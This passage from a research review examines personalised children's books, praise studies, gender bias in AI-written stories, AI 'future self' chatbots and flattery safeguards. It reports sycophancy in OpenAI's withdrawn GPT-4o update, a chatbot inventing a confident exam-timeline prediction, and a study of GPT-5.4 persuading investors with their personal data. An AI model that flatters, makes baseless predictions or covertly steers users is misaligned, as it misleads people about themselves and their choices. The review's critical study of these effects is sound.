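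SCBWI, a professional society of children's book writers and illustrators, also objects that AI-generated books devalue both young people and the craft of writing for them. Hardly anyone in these disputes seems to ask whether reading about their own heroics changes how children see themselves.

### Smiles, new words and talk about oneself

Much of the research on personalised books comes from Natalia Kucirkova, a researcher in Norway and Britain who studies children's reading. Her early experiments were small and used books made for the purpose. In *Parents reading with their toddlers* (2013), Kucirkova, Messer and Whitelock watched seven parents read with their children, who were between 12 and 33 months old. The children smiled, laughed and vocalised more with a book made about them than with a comparable book that wasn't about them.

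Kucirkova, Messer and Sheehy then tested word learning in *Reading personalized books with preschool children enhances their word acquisition* (2014). Eighteen children aged three or four heard a book with both personalised and non-personalised sections. Both kinds of section contained words the children didn't know, and they learned more of the words from the personalised sections. Because each child heard both kinds, differences between quick and slow learners can't explain the result. Livelier reading by the adult on the pages about the child might explain it.

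The finding fits other research on self-reference, including the experiment in which three-year-olds did better on the names of objects that were "theirs". *The Distance Between the "Self" and the "Other" in Children's Digital Books* (Kucirkova and Littleton, 2020) reviews earlier research in which pupils aged 7 to 9 wrote and spelled better when exercises included them as the subject, by name or as "I". A parent who wants to teach a child the word "lighthouse" could reasonably make the child the lighthouse keeper in a story.

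Children also talked about themselves more when the books were personalised. Kucirkova and Littleton interpret this as a sign of heightened self-focus and count it among the drawbacks. Of these results, this is the closest to evidence of an effect on self-concept, but it falls short because a child who points at a page and shouts "That's me! I've got a red bike!" is talking about beliefs they already have.

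The same review mentions possible therapeutic uses for personalised books, such as raising self-esteem and confidence, but reports no effect size.

### Does a namesake set a good example?

Many parents who order a story about their child hope it will improve the child's behaviour. For example, a boy who won't share his toys gets a book in which a boy with his name shares a magic kite. A respectable theory supports this hope. Children learn partly by watching others, and they more readily copy people they identify with. A character based on the child is probably the easiest one to identify with.

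Kumst and Scarf (2015), in *Your wish is my command!*, tested the idea on patience. They gave 83 children, aged about three, a task that is hard at that age. Each child sat in front of a small gift box and would also get the contents of a bigger one if they didn't peek before the experimenter came back, up to 15 minutes later. The parents then took home a picture book and were asked to read it to their child every night for a week, after which the children took the test again.

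In two versions of the book, a wizard or fairy godmother offers two royal children a small present now or a better one later. The impatient child gets a lollipop, and the patient one waits and gets a teddy bear or toy car. These versions differed only in that one gave the patient prince or princess the reader's own name. A third version, for comparison, had the same pictures but no waiting.

| Book | Children | Average wait before (minutes) | Average wait after (minutes) |
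|---|---|---|---|
| Patient hero with the child's name | 27 | 7.94 | 8.21 |
| Patient hero with another name | 27 | 7.18 | 8.03 |
| No lesson about waiting | 29 | 8.29 | 7.96 |

Neither story made a significant difference, and children who heard about a namesake who waited improved slightly less than those who heard about a stranger. Thirty children had waited the full 15 minutes the first time and so couldn't improve. Without them, waiting times rose a little in all three groups, which suggests the children were simply more at ease on their second visit.

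The experiment could have missed a small benefit, because there were 27 children in a group and waits varied by six or seven minutes from child to child. The stories were also personalised only by name, and the princess in the pictures looked the same for every girl. An AI storybook with the child's face on each page might work better, but that is a guess.

Kumst and Scarf describe an earlier experiment in which researchers told some preschoolers they had heard that the children were very patient and could do boring things for a long time. Other preschoolers heard a story in which a patient child got two gifts and an impulsive child got one. The children told they were patient waited significantly longer than the control group. Those who heard the story waited about a minute longer on average, which wasn't a significant difference.

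That is the effect of a social label, and it suggests that telling a child "you are patient" may do more than telling them about a patient hero. The labelled children may also have been trying to meet the expectations of an adult in the room. A parent reading an AI storybook can easily turn the fiction into a label by adding "just like you!" at the end of the page. None of these experiments separated the effect of the book from the effect of such remarks.

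*Do storybooks with anthropomorphized animal characters promote prosocial behaviors in young children?* (Larsen, Lee and Ganea, 2018) tested how stories affect sharing in 96 children aged four to six. The children heard either a story about sharing, with human or animal characters, or an unrelated story, and then had a chance to give away stickers. Those who heard about human characters became more generous, and the others became less generous. A hero who resembles the child may therefore encourage sharing, at least for a few minutes. But none of the characters was named after the child, and the study measured generosity rather than children's beliefs about themselves. For a worried parent, a more useful test of sharing would compare a book containing the child's name with the same book without it.

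### Why some distance may help

The Wonderbly child finds their own name at the end of the story. For Kucirkova and Littleton, this illustrates both the appeal and the weakness of personalised books. They think of reading as a journey from the reader's own life to a character's. Familiar names, rooms and pets shorten the journey, so a reluctant reader is more likely to set out, but the child meets only themselves at the end. To follow a story about a girl who herds reindeer, a city child has to work out what someone unlike them wants and fears, and on this view that effort is how children learn about other people.

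In their model, children learn most somewhere between the familiar and the strange, so more distance isn't always better. They compare the distance to an elastic band, which can stretch or slacken to suit the child. The paper is theoretical. It doesn't give a way to measure whether a particular book is too close, or show that children who read many books about themselves understand others less well.

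Distance may also help children with difficult feelings. A boy who is ashamed of being afraid of the dark can discuss a frightened rabbit without admitting his own fear. If the frightened character has his name and face, the book reveals his fear to whoever reads it aloud. Kucirkova and Littleton cite research in which a more distant point of view helped children process strong emotions. They also note that even the general "you", as in "you can't win every time", presents a private upset as something that happens to everyone.

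However, using a child's own name doesn't always make a story feel more personal. In *The "Batman Effect"* (2017), White, Prager and colleagues gave 180 children aged four and six a dull task for ten minutes, with a tempting video game nearby. Some children asked themselves "Am I working hard?", some used their own name ("Is Hannah working hard?"), and some dressed up as a character such as Batman and asked the same about the character. The children in costume worked longest, followed by those who used their own names, then those who said "I".

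Hearing about themselves in the third person, as Hannah would in a bedtime story about her, may give children a little distance, though less than pretending to be somebody else. The comparison with bedtime stories is loose, since these children were playing a part during a chore, not listening to a story about something that upset them. Still, it gives parents who want to help with a fear some reason to try a story about a rabbit before one about their child.

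### A fable with the child's own fear in it

After a psychological assessment, some therapists explain the results to the child through a fable whose hero has similar troubles. In *Effect of Personalization in Children's Fables*, Aschieri, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) tested how personalized such a fable needs to be. They randomly assigned 222 Italian schoolchildren aged 9 and 10, none of whom was in treatment, to one of four versions.

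Each child answered eight open questions on topics such as their fears, strengths, looks and the people they admired. Five to seven days later, they read a fable on their own in a quiet room. In every version, a child must face a great fear in front of other children and meets an admired figure who encourages them to use their strengths. The other children respond with curiosity and acceptance. The moral is that many children have such difficulties, and that it is usually better to express oneself than to worry about being judged.

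Right after reading the fable, the children chose among five emoticons to show whether they liked it, wanted to keep it, felt understood and supported by it, and found its solution useful. The table gives the average score for what the researchers call affective engagement.

| Version | What it said about the child | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Not personalised | Nothing, not even the hero's gender | 29.56 |
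| Minimal | Name, gender and age | 34.78 |
| Moderate | The same, plus looks, a fear and a strength | 34.78 |
| Full | The same, plus the child's peer group and an admired helper | 33.71 |

All three personalised versions scored significantly higher than the plain one, and they didn't differ significantly from each other. Aschieri and colleagues had expected engagement to rise with each added layer, but the name, gender and age seem to have been enough. This is useful for anyone considering giving a storybook company a child's fears and photographs, although the experiment didn't test pictures.

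The children probably did prefer the personalised fables, but the published figures are too inconsistent to support a precise effect size. The paper reports d = 0.41, but its averages and standard deviations give about 0.78. The main comparison includes 170 children, 39 with the plain fable and 131 with a personalised one, and the paper doesn't explain what happened to the other 52. The reported scores are also too high to be simple totals, since four questions with five possible answers add up to at most 20.

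The plain fable may also have sounded stilted, because Italian marks gender on many adjectives and participles and the story never revealed whether its hero was a boy or a girl. The researchers asked whether the fable was easy to read and whether it was too long, and found no differences. But answers to the two questions were only weakly related (a reliability of 0.35, where 0.7 is a common minimum), so they are a poor check.

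The experiment measured how children felt about a story only once, immediately after they read it. Feeling understood by a fable is close to accepting a description of oneself as true, and a child who feels understood may be more willing to believe what comes next. Aschieri and colleagues didn't ask whether the children saw themselves as braver afterwards, and they don't mention using AI to write the fables.

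### Praise for the hero

In a typical story starring the reader, the child saves the village and everyone tells her how brave and clever she is. This praises her character more than what she did. Psychologists have studied how children react to such praise from adults, and the findings raise some concerns.

The best-known experiments are in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (1998), by Claudia Mueller and Carol Dweck. In the first of six, 128 American children aged about 10 to 12 solved some puzzles, and the experimenter told them all that they had done very well. The experimenter also told some that they must be smart at these problems and others that they must have worked hard, but said nothing more to the rest. The children then chose what kind of problems to do next. About two-thirds of those praised for being smart chose problems that would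 let them do well, compared with 8% of those praised for effort. Nearly all the others in the effort group chose problems they would learn from, even if they wouldn't look smart.

The children then tried a much harder set of puzzles, and all of them were told they had done badly. Those praised for intelligence enjoyed the puzzles less, were less keen to continue and did worse on a final set that was as easy as the first. They were also more likely to blame their failure on a lack of ability. This result is the most relevant to self-concept, because one compliment had apparently taught them to treat a bad score as evidence that they weren't smart.

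Some later attempts to repeat this have failed. Yue Li and Timothy Bates (2019) used a similar procedure with several hundred Chinese schoolchildren and found little evidence that praise for intelligence harmed their performance after a failure. The children's beliefs about whether ability can change were also only weakly related to their grades. Differences between the countries or in the wording might explain the conflicting results, but the original effect may also be smaller than it appeared in the first experiments.

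In *On Feeding Those Hungry for Praise* (2014), the Dutch psychologist Eddie Brummelman and colleagues had 313 children aged 8 to 13 play a computer game. Before the children won or lost, some read praise for themselves ("you're great"), some read praise for what they had done ("you did a great job"), and some read none. Children praised for themselves felt more ashamed when they lost, especially if they already had low self-esteem.

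Exaggerated praise can also discourage some children from taking on challenges. "*That's Not Just Beautiful—That's Incredibly Beautiful!*" (2014) reports an experiment in which 240 children aged 8 to 12 copied a Van Gogh painting at a science museum. Each child then received a note, supposedly from a professional painter, that called their drawing "beautiful" or "incredibly beautiful", or didn't praise it. Next, they chose between easy and difficult pictures to copy. After the inflated praise, children with low self-esteem chose easier pictures, while those with high self-esteem chose harder ones. Brummelman and colleagues argue that "incredibly beautiful" sets a standard that children who already doubt themselves would rather not risk falling short of.

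Adults in the same research gave more inflated praise to children with low self-esteem, presumably to cheer them up. A storybook that casts a girl as the bravest in the kingdom is an obvious present if she lacks confidence, so these books may tend to reach the children for whom such praise works worst.

For *When Parents' Praise Inflates, Children's Self-Esteem Deflates* (2017), Brummelman and colleagues also observed how 120 parents praised their children, aged 7 to 11, and measured the children's self-esteem and narcissism over the following months. Children whose parents gave more inflated praise later had lower self-esteem. Among those whose self-esteem was already high, inflated praise instead predicted more narcissism. Praise that wasn't inflated predicted neither. The researchers didn't assign parents to a kind of praise, so something else about the parents or children could explain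 part of the link. They also measured self-esteem, not self-concept.

Applying these findings to storybooks is an extrapolation, because the praise in a story is for things the child never did. A seven-year-old knows she hasn't tamed a dragon and may discount the praise. She also can't fail at taming dragons in real life, and the harm in the experiments usually appeared after a child failed or faced a new challenge. The risk is probably greater when the story stays close to real life. If Hannah later struggles with maths at school, "Hannah was a maths genius" is more likely to hurt her than "Hannah was queen of the moon". A parent can ask the AI system for a hero who tries three knots before one holds, which gives the other characters something specific to admire.

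### Who gets to be "she"?

An AI storybook also gives a child a cast of characters. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) tested what gender language models give to animals when the prompt doesn't specify one. They had six models continue a line in which a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit says, "I must go to the river" (or to a farm, kitchen or store). They sorted the resulting 23,800 continuations, each up to three sentences long, by the pronouns used for the animal.

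Only 513 of the animals (2.2%) were "she", and 9,673 (40.6%) were "he". For the rest, the model wrote "it" or repeated a noun such as "the bear". GPT-5.1 made 65.2% of its animals male, while OLMo3, an open model, made only 11.5% male. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest share of female animals, at 3.8%. Mistral Medium wrote nine female animals in 4,200 stories, all of them cats.

About 1,300 people had earlier continued nearly the same line, but only with the river, so a fair comparison uses only the models' river stories.

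| Who wrote it | "He" | "She" | "It", "they" or no pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 39.8% | 13.4% | 46.7% |
| Models, river | 31.6% | 2.8% | 65.6% |
| Models, all four places | 40.6% | 2.2% | 57.2% |

In the like-for-like comparison, the models wrote fewer male animals than people did, and only about a fifth as many female ones. As a result, 92% of the models' gendered animals were male, compared with 75% of people's. Walsh told the University of Washington (2026) that the models had "basically erased female animal characters". The researchers suspect that developers trained the models to avoid gender where it is unclear, and that this mostly removed "she". The human writers were volunteers who read a data journalism site, so they may not write as most parents would.

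Finkley and colleagues measured only the texts and left the effect on readers to later research. Their stories also had no child in them. In a book about Hannah, the parent has already specified that the hero is "she", so the bias would show in the pronouns given to the other characters, such as the owl, the bear and the shopkeeper.

How a model describes Hannah herself may matter more. *Biased Tales* (2025), a study of how gender and culture affect the heroes of AI-written children's stories, found about 55% more appearance-related attributes when the hero was a girl than when it was a boy. An older study that Finkley and colleagues cite found a similar pattern in stories by GPT-3, an early language model, which tended to describe female characters by their looks and associate male ones with power. It is harder for a girl to decide that a heroine with shining curls is nothing like her when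 the heroine has her name and photograph than when she reads an ordinary book, but none of these studies asked girls what they made of the stories.

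## Can AI-written stories about the self help people change?

AI-written stories about the self can improve people's mood and help them picture their future more clearly, at least briefly. There is much less evidence that they change what people do. Researchers have tested rewritten accounts of bad experiences, retellings of personal stories, conversations with a simulated future self, and videos of an improved version of the user. In all of these, the user knows the content is meant to change how they see themselves. Researchers measured effort only in the video studies.

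### Rewriting a stressful experience

Cognitive reframing is a therapy technique in which people learn to see a distressing event in a more balanced way. "I'm a failure" might become "I missed one deadline, and I can plan better for the next." People normally work out the new view themselves, often with a therapist's help. *Rewriting the Self* (Yang, Yessenbayev and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an AI system writes the new view for them in the first person.

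The 28 participants, all but one of them graduate students in the northeastern United States, each wrote about a recent stressful experience. GPT-4o then identified the thoughts and feelings in the account, challenged any distorted thinking and rewrote the account to fit the person's values and goals. Participants saw only the rewritten account. They rated their own account and then the AI's on five-point scales.

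| What participants rated | Average change from own text to AI text | Participants whose rating moved that way |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the person they hoped to be | +0.61 | 54% |
| Closeness to who they felt they were | −1.29 | 68% |
| Ownership of the text | −1.93 | 79% |

The participants rated two texts, not themselves. Someone can think the AI's version sounds more like the person they hope to be without becoming more like that person. The drop in ownership is unsurprising, since the participants hadn't written the second text.

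Participants felt better after reading it. Their negative emotions fell by 0.61 points out of five and the intensity of their emotions by 1.39 out of ten, while their positive emotions hardly changed. But there was no comparison group, and participants gave their first ratings just after writing about something stressful, so they might have calmed down anyway.

The participants then edited the AI's text and explained their changes. One objected to a sentence in which they "commit" to embracing their identity, because they weren't confident enough to say that. Another corrected a misreading of what had happened. A third complained that the rewrite had "smoothed over all the jagged parts I wanted to keep". One man, who couldn't visit his family because of his visa, dismissed the line about finding ways to stay connected as "empty talk". He also said the text made him feel inadequate, because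 he couldn't take the steps it set out for him.

Some participants objected to the AI writing as "I". "Why are you trying to be me?" one asked, about sentences that gave her tasks in the first person. Another said the AI was "putting words in my mouth" but would have accepted the same suggestions if they hadn't been written as though the participant were speaking. Others preferred the first person. An international student said it felt like hearing his own thoughts, so he didn't feel judged, and another participant said reading the text aloud sounded like a promise to act. First-person wording seems to make suggestions easier to accept when they fit the person and more irritating when they don't.

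### One story, several versions

Another approach is to give people several AI versions of their story and then have them write the final one themselves. *The House with a Million Windows* (Kommers, Hemment and colleagues, 2026) describes a text adventure that does this. The user meets a gatekeeper at a house and tells him, in up to 300 words, a true story that still troubles them. Inside, they look through three windows, each showing the story rewritten in the style of a famous work. One version resembles *Pride and Prejudice*, with ironic narration and a plot full of misunderstandings. The user then goes back outside and retells the story in their own words.

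Forty people in Britain and Ireland tried it, typically taking 52 minutes. Before and after, they filled in a narrative identity questionnaire, which measures how strongly people use stories to make sense of who they are. The average score rose from 4.55 to 4.75. The rise was fairly consistent across participants (0.67 standard deviations of the individual changes) but modest compared with the differences between people (about 0.4 standard deviations of their scores).

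The study had no control group, so the AI versions may not have caused the rise. Writing about a troubling event twice might have had the same effect. People who have just spent most of an hour on their own story may also be more likely to agree that stories matter to them. A higher score doesn't show that participants had come to see themselves as kinder or more capable. Kommers and colleagues did not test whether the change lasted.

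The retold stories were more positive on average than the originals, but they also contained more language associated with sadness, fear and anger, so people hadn't simply added a happy ending. Participants could look at the AI versions while they wrote, so they may have borrowed some of this language.

Ten experts in AI and storytelling also tried the game. Most found the AI's prose clichéd or overwrought, but some thought that disagreeing with an inaccurate version of their experience usefully made them think about what had really happened. A bad imitation of Jane Austen is also obviously not the user's own voice, so it avoids the objection that Yang and colleagues' participants had to AI writing as "I".

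Retelling their life stories can help people even without AI. Kommers and colleagues describe research from 2023 in which Benjamin Rogers and others used the hero's journey, a common plot in which someone leaves familiar life, overcomes trials and returns changed. In this kind of experiment, people tell a story from their life, answer fixed questions that draw out how it fits the plot, and then tell it again. Retelling their lives this way made people feel that their lives were more meaningful.

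The two studies measured different outcomes, so they can't show whether the AI versions work better than fixed questions. An AI system can offer more variety, which may matter because the hero's journey requires a happy ending and puts one person at the centre. A fair test would give one group the AI versions and another group written questions, and give both the same time to retell their stories.

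### A chat with yourself at 60

Future self-continuity is how connected a person feels to the person they will be years from now. People who feel more connected tend to save more and do better academically, so researchers have looked for ways to strengthen the feeling. In *Future You*, Pataranutaporn, Winson and colleagues (2024) strengthened this feeling with a chatbot that played the user at age 60.

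Users aged 18 to 30 first answered questions about their lives, including their high and low points, and about what they hoped to achieve. The system aged a photo of each user and used their answers to invent "future memories". For example, someone who wanted to teach biology in Boston might get a memory of helping a struggling student pass. Users then chatted with a simulated version of their older self for 10 to 30 minutes.

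The 344 participants were randomly assigned to four groups. The table shows the average changes on seven-point scales, measured straight afterwards.

| Group | People | Future self-continuity | Anxiety | Self-esteem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about their life, then chat with future self | 73 | +0.42 | −0.68 | +0.10 |
| Questions about their life only | 76 | +0.22 | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| Chat with an ordinary assistant | 103 | +0.06 | −0.12 | +0.10 |
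| Neither | 92 | 0.00 | +0.21 | −0.03 |

The second group makes it possible to estimate what the AI added. Answering the questions raised future self-continuity by 0.22 points, about half of the total gain, and the chat accounted for the other 0.20. The chat's effect was small, about 0.3 standard deviations, but statistically significant.

The chat had a larger effect on anxiety, which hardly changed in people who only answered the questions. But the difference between talking to the future self and talking to an ordinary chatbot wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.059), so some of the relief may come from having any friendly conversation. People felt closer to their future selves, but their self-esteem and optimism didn't change significantly.

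The future self was also bound to be reassuring. The instructions to the model described the user as "a successful" member of their chosen profession, and the memories came from the user's own hopes. The chatbot therefore told a nervous student that things had worked out, though it had no information about whether they would. It did mention that the future might differ from what the user expected. People may also have felt more similar to this older self because their view of themselves had moved towards the chatbot's personality, an effect Li and colleagues found with an ordinary chatbot.

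A follow-up with the same main title, *Future You* (Albrecht, Yin and colleagues, 2025), compared future selves presented as text, as a clone of the user's voice, or as a talking avatar with the user's aged face. A control group talked to a neutral voice chatbot. Each group had 23 people, and conversations lasted about seven minutes. All three versions raised future self-continuity by 0.60 to 0.76 points more than the control, with no significant difference between them. A cloned voice and a moving face seem to add little to a written chat, although a modest advantage could easily go undetected in groups of 23.

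The paper's results don't support its abstract's claim that emotional well-being and motivation were better than in the control group. After correction for multiple comparisons, the groups did not differ significantly in emotions, motivation or hope. Hope rose significantly in each future-self group and not in the control group, but that alone doesn't show that the groups differed. In the 2024 study, the largest gain was in how similar people felt to their future selves. The 2025 study found no significant effect on similarity, and its most consistent gain was in how vividly people could imagine their future selves.

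### Writing the reply yourself

*Letters from Future Self* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI future self with the same exercise done without AI. All 36 participants, young South Koreans thinking about their careers, described themselves three years in the future and wrote a letter to that future self. Then 12 of them imagined being their future self and wrote the reply, 12 received a reply written by GPT-4o, and 12 chatted with an AI version of their future self.

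The results were similar in all three groups, so the table combines them. All scores are out of seven.

| Measure | Before | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail in which they pictured their future | 4.00 | 5.24 | 4.94 |
| Sense of a clear career identity | 4.30 | 5.13 | 4.85 |
| Career stress | 3.68 | 2.92 | 3.13 |
| Connection with their future self | 5.19 | 5.69 | 5.33 |
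| Belief in their ability to reach goals | 5.08 | 5.52 | 5.33 |

The first three changes were still significant after a week. Participants' gain in connection with their future self had mostly faded, and their belief in their ability to reach goals was no longer significantly higher than before the exercise. Because everyone wrote a letter, the experiment can't show how much people would have improved without the exercise. It is also too small to show that the AI works as well as writing by hand, since with 12 people in a group it could reliably detect only a very large difference.

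People who received a letter from the AI were more satisfied with the exercise (6.38 out of 7) than those who wrote their own reply (5.88) or chatted (5.21). The writers found it hard to imagine their lives in three years, and one worried about producing a "rosy fantasy". One person who received a letter said that writing it themselves would have taken much more time and commitment.

That time and commitment may be part of why the exercise works. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, without AI, in which some students wrote a letter to their future selves and others also wrote a reply as their future selves. Those who wrote the reply gained more in future self-continuity, career planning and willingness to put studying before immediate rewards. When AI writes the letter from the future self, the user no longer does the step that led to those larger gains.

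A chatbot playing a user's future self can also make predictions it has no basis for. One of Jeon and colleagues' participants asked their future self how many years it would take to pass an exam, and the chatbot answered that they could do it within two. A student who believed this might plan their studies around a guess.

### Your own face on a fitter body

He, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, tested whether seeing an improved version of oneself makes people exercise harder. They filmed six fit models doing two exercises, then used AI to put each participant's face on the body of the model they had chosen. Every day, participants did crunches and held a wall-sit (sitting against a wall without a chair) until they couldn't continue. They watched a 30-to-40-second video before each exercise.

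In a one-week experiment with 28 people, the videos improved crunches but not wall-sits, compared with a group that got only spoken instructions. A third group heard AI-written encouragement in clones of their own voices. The encouragement had no reliable benefit, and many in that group found the recordings funny or distracting.

The researchers then ran a four-week experiment with 31 people, 18 of whom had taken part in the first. By the final week, the video group had improved since day one by 31 percentage points more than the control group in wall-sits and 28 more in crunches. If someone in the control group had gone from 20 crunches to 30, a comparable person in the video group would have reached about 36.

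The videos helped most at the start. The video group's interest in the exercises peaked after five to seven days, and by the last week the two groups were improving at about the same rate. He and colleagues think participants had by then adopted the person in the video as a standard for themselves. This is plausible, but participants kept watching the videos throughout, so the study can't show whether they would keep that standard without the videos.

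Only 15 people were still taking part at the end. The control participants who stayed had enjoyed the exercises more at the start than those who left, which should have made the videos look less effective. A bigger problem is that the control group saw no AI video. Daily videos of a stranger doing good crunches might have helped just as much. In the storybook experiment on patience, which made this kind of comparison, giving the patient hero the child's own name made no difference. Swapping faces in only half of the exercise videos would show whether the participant's own face matters.

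### Motivation or a substitute for effort?

An attractive picture of the person someone hopes to be could motivate them by making the goal clearer and more believable. It could also give them some of the satisfaction of success in advance, so they feel less need to work for it. In either case, we would expect people to feel good straight afterwards and the text to seem close to their hopes, so neither the +0.61 in Yang and colleagues' study nor a rise in future self-continuity is evidence for one effect over the other.

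AI-written stories about the self could motivate people or replace their own effort. A study could test this by giving some job seekers an AI letter from a future self who has found work and asking others to write the letter themselves. If the AI letter motivates people, those who receive it should send at least as many applications over the following month as those who write their own. If it replaces effort, they should send fewer, even if they feel more hopeful. One of Jeon and colleagues' participants was determined to study hard and pass an exam that year after reading the AI's letter, but the researchers didn't follow up on whether the participant did so.

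The exercise study did measure effort, and its results suggest that the videos motivated participants. But participants had to exercise straight after each video and record the result, so unlike someone reading an encouraging letter in bed, they had little chance to enjoy the fantasy without acting on it.

Older research that didn't use AI-written stories also measured behaviour. Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite a study in which bank customers who saw pictures of their future selves were 16% more likely to pay into a retirement account than a control group. In another, convicted offenders talked to an older version of themselves in virtual reality, and a week later they were drinking and overspending less. These results show that a vivid future self can affect what people do. However, seeing an aged face reminds customers that they will grow old without suggesting that they will be rich,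 so they still have a reason to save. A chatbot's account of a successful career is different because it describes the goal as already achieved.

The distance between the person and the ideal probably matters too. Yang and colleagues suggest that an attainable ideal encourages people while a remote one makes them feel worse, and some participants' comments fit this. One person in the exercise study had roughly doubled their crunches and still found the standard in the video out of reach. An ideal can also be too close, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues cite research in which people were more likely to act on their intentions if they felt connected to their future self but different from it. Researchers could test the effect of distance by showing some people a version of themselves doing slightly more crunches than they can manage now, and others a version doing twice as many, then counting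 their crunches for several weeks after the videos stop.

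## Which safeguards exist, and do they work?

Companies can train a chatbot to flatter less, and some evidence suggests that they have. Nobody knows whether any safeguard protects people's beliefs about themselves, because researchers have instead measured models' answers, people's decisions and people's views of a quarrel. Warning labels, the most directly tested safeguard, lowered people's trust in a flattering chatbot but did not clearly weaken its effect on them.

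### Rules against flattery

OpenAI already had a rule against flattery when it released the flattering ChatGPT update that it withdrew in April 2025. The rule was in its Model Spec, a public document about how the company wants its models to behave. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Mowshowitz, lists "Don't be sycophantic" among the rules in the February 2025 version. The Decoder's *openai is thinking about a grown up mode* reports that OpenAI wanted its models to act like a "firm sounding board" and not "a sponge that doles out praise".

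*SpecEval* (2025) uses the episode as an example of a model breaking its developer's own rules. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI admits in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it focused too much on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. techyes' *Openai chatgpt sycophancy update what went wrong* reports that the update did well in automated tests and user trials, but some expert testers thought the chatbot seemed "slightly off". OpenAI released it anyway, and later said it should have paid more attention to those testers.

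Developers now measure flattery more often. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic answers to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to under 6%. Anthropic's safety reports for its Claude 4.5 models, called system cards, included scores for sycophancy and for encouraging users' delusions. Another model graded these behaviors in simulated conversations. Such scores can show that one model flatters less than another, but simulated conversations are a poor test of how a model will describe someone in a recap of a year of their chats.

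OpenAI also tests how well its models follow the Model Spec as a whole. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, report that compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Part of the increase is expected, since OpenAI changed the Spec after training the older models. The test has 596 prompts for 225 points in the Spec, or between two and three per point. These are enough for a rough overall score but far too few to estimate how often a model flatters people. The prompts also describe simple everyday situations, and the grader is another OpenAI model.

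OpenAI revised the Spec again on 29 October 2026. The new version has five core values, including honesty and support for people's ability to make their own choices (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI criticises models that optimise "for immediate approval". If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can point out that they might regret it, but it shouldn't make the decision for them.

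The 2025 version of the Model Spec made the rule against sycophancy a "user-level" rule, which Mowshowitz notes that users can explicitly override. Unless OpenAI has since given it a higher rank, someone who asks for only compliments can have them. The Spec also describes only how models should behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

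Anthropic's equivalent, the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, asks Claude to avoid sycophancy and not to encourage people to rely on it when that isn't in their interest. Mowshowitz thinks the two companies' approaches are diverging, with OpenAI relying on rules and Anthropic on character. No published experiment compares how the two approaches affect users' views of themselves.

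On the day it revised the Spec, OpenAI also changed GPT-6 in ChatGPT to "reduce overly flattering language", according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The change applied to users on the free and cheapest paid plans and to those who hadn't signed in. Plus and Pro subscribers got it only in the model that takes over when they reach their message limit. In its note, OpenAI doesn't explain the difference or say how much less flattering the answers became.

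### Permission to use personal facts

A company can also limit the information its chatbot uses about the user. ChatGPT's yearly recap depends on the user's memory settings, and OpenAI says the recap leaves out Temporary Chats. The company also says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asks it to. Users can also delete the recap.

These controls limit which facts the system can use, but not how it uses them. This matters for flattery because, according to techyes, OpenAI said memory can make sycophancy worse. OpenAI (2025) promised in the October 2025 version of the Spec that personalization in ChatGPT would never override anything ranked above a "guideline". The rule against sycophancy ranked higher, so a chatbot that had learned from someone's history that they like praise would still have broken it by flattering them.

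A chatbot can be more influential when it has facts about a user, even if it doesn't flatter them. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 American investors to rank three drug companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and the researchers chose them so that any order was defensible. Each participant then discussed the ranking with GPT-5.4, which argued for an order the researchers had assigned it in advance. Afterwards, participants ranked the companies again.

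For half of the participants, the model received their answers to a questionnaire about facts such as their age, job, income, household and values, and had to connect every argument to their lives. For example, it might tell someone who valued security that they would "rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". The other half heard arguments based on the same evidence, in the same order, but without the personal facts. The researchers also varied whether the chatbot's manner matched the participant's personality, which made no clear difference to people's decisions.

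| Average result | Without personal facts | With personal facts |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Movement towards the AI's ranking (4 is the most possible) | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Felt that the AI had influenced them (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Thought the AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Quality of the AI's answers (1–7) | 5.92 | 5.86 |
| Willingness to use it again (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.29 |

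Personal facts made people more likely to change their minds, but didn't significantly change any of their seven ratings of the AI, including trust, intelligence and likeability. A company that judged its chatbot only by what users thought of it would have missed the extra influence.

Participants whose chatbot used personal facts were much more likely to say that it had tailored its advice to them, and they felt more influenced by it. Noticing the influence evidently didn't stop it, which is a bad sign for safeguards that rely on people being aware of how a system uses their data.

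The effect on decisions was also narrower than it appears from the rankings. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to invest in each company. After the conversation, the AI's first choice had gained about 27 points on its last choice, with or without personal facts. The personal arguments may mainly have reversed close calls, where a small change of opinion can put one company above another.

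The experiment was about drug companies, not participants' opinions of themselves, and the AI was instructed to persuade. It is still relevant because a recap can similarly connect a general claim to a fact from the user's life. A user may find "You value stability" more convincing after a reminder that they have two children and a mortgage, although neither fact shows that they value stability.

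Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes new guidance in the Model Spec on how memories and past conversations should inform the model's understanding of what people want. In Mowshowitz's summary, the model should not overgeneralise from what it knows or reveal private information, and should preferably work the facts in "silently or naturally". This makes answers smoother and suits requests such as restaurant recommendations, where people don't want a list of sources. But it is the wrong default for describing someone's character, because readers can't check a claim without knowing what it is based on.

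### Rewriting a flattering recap

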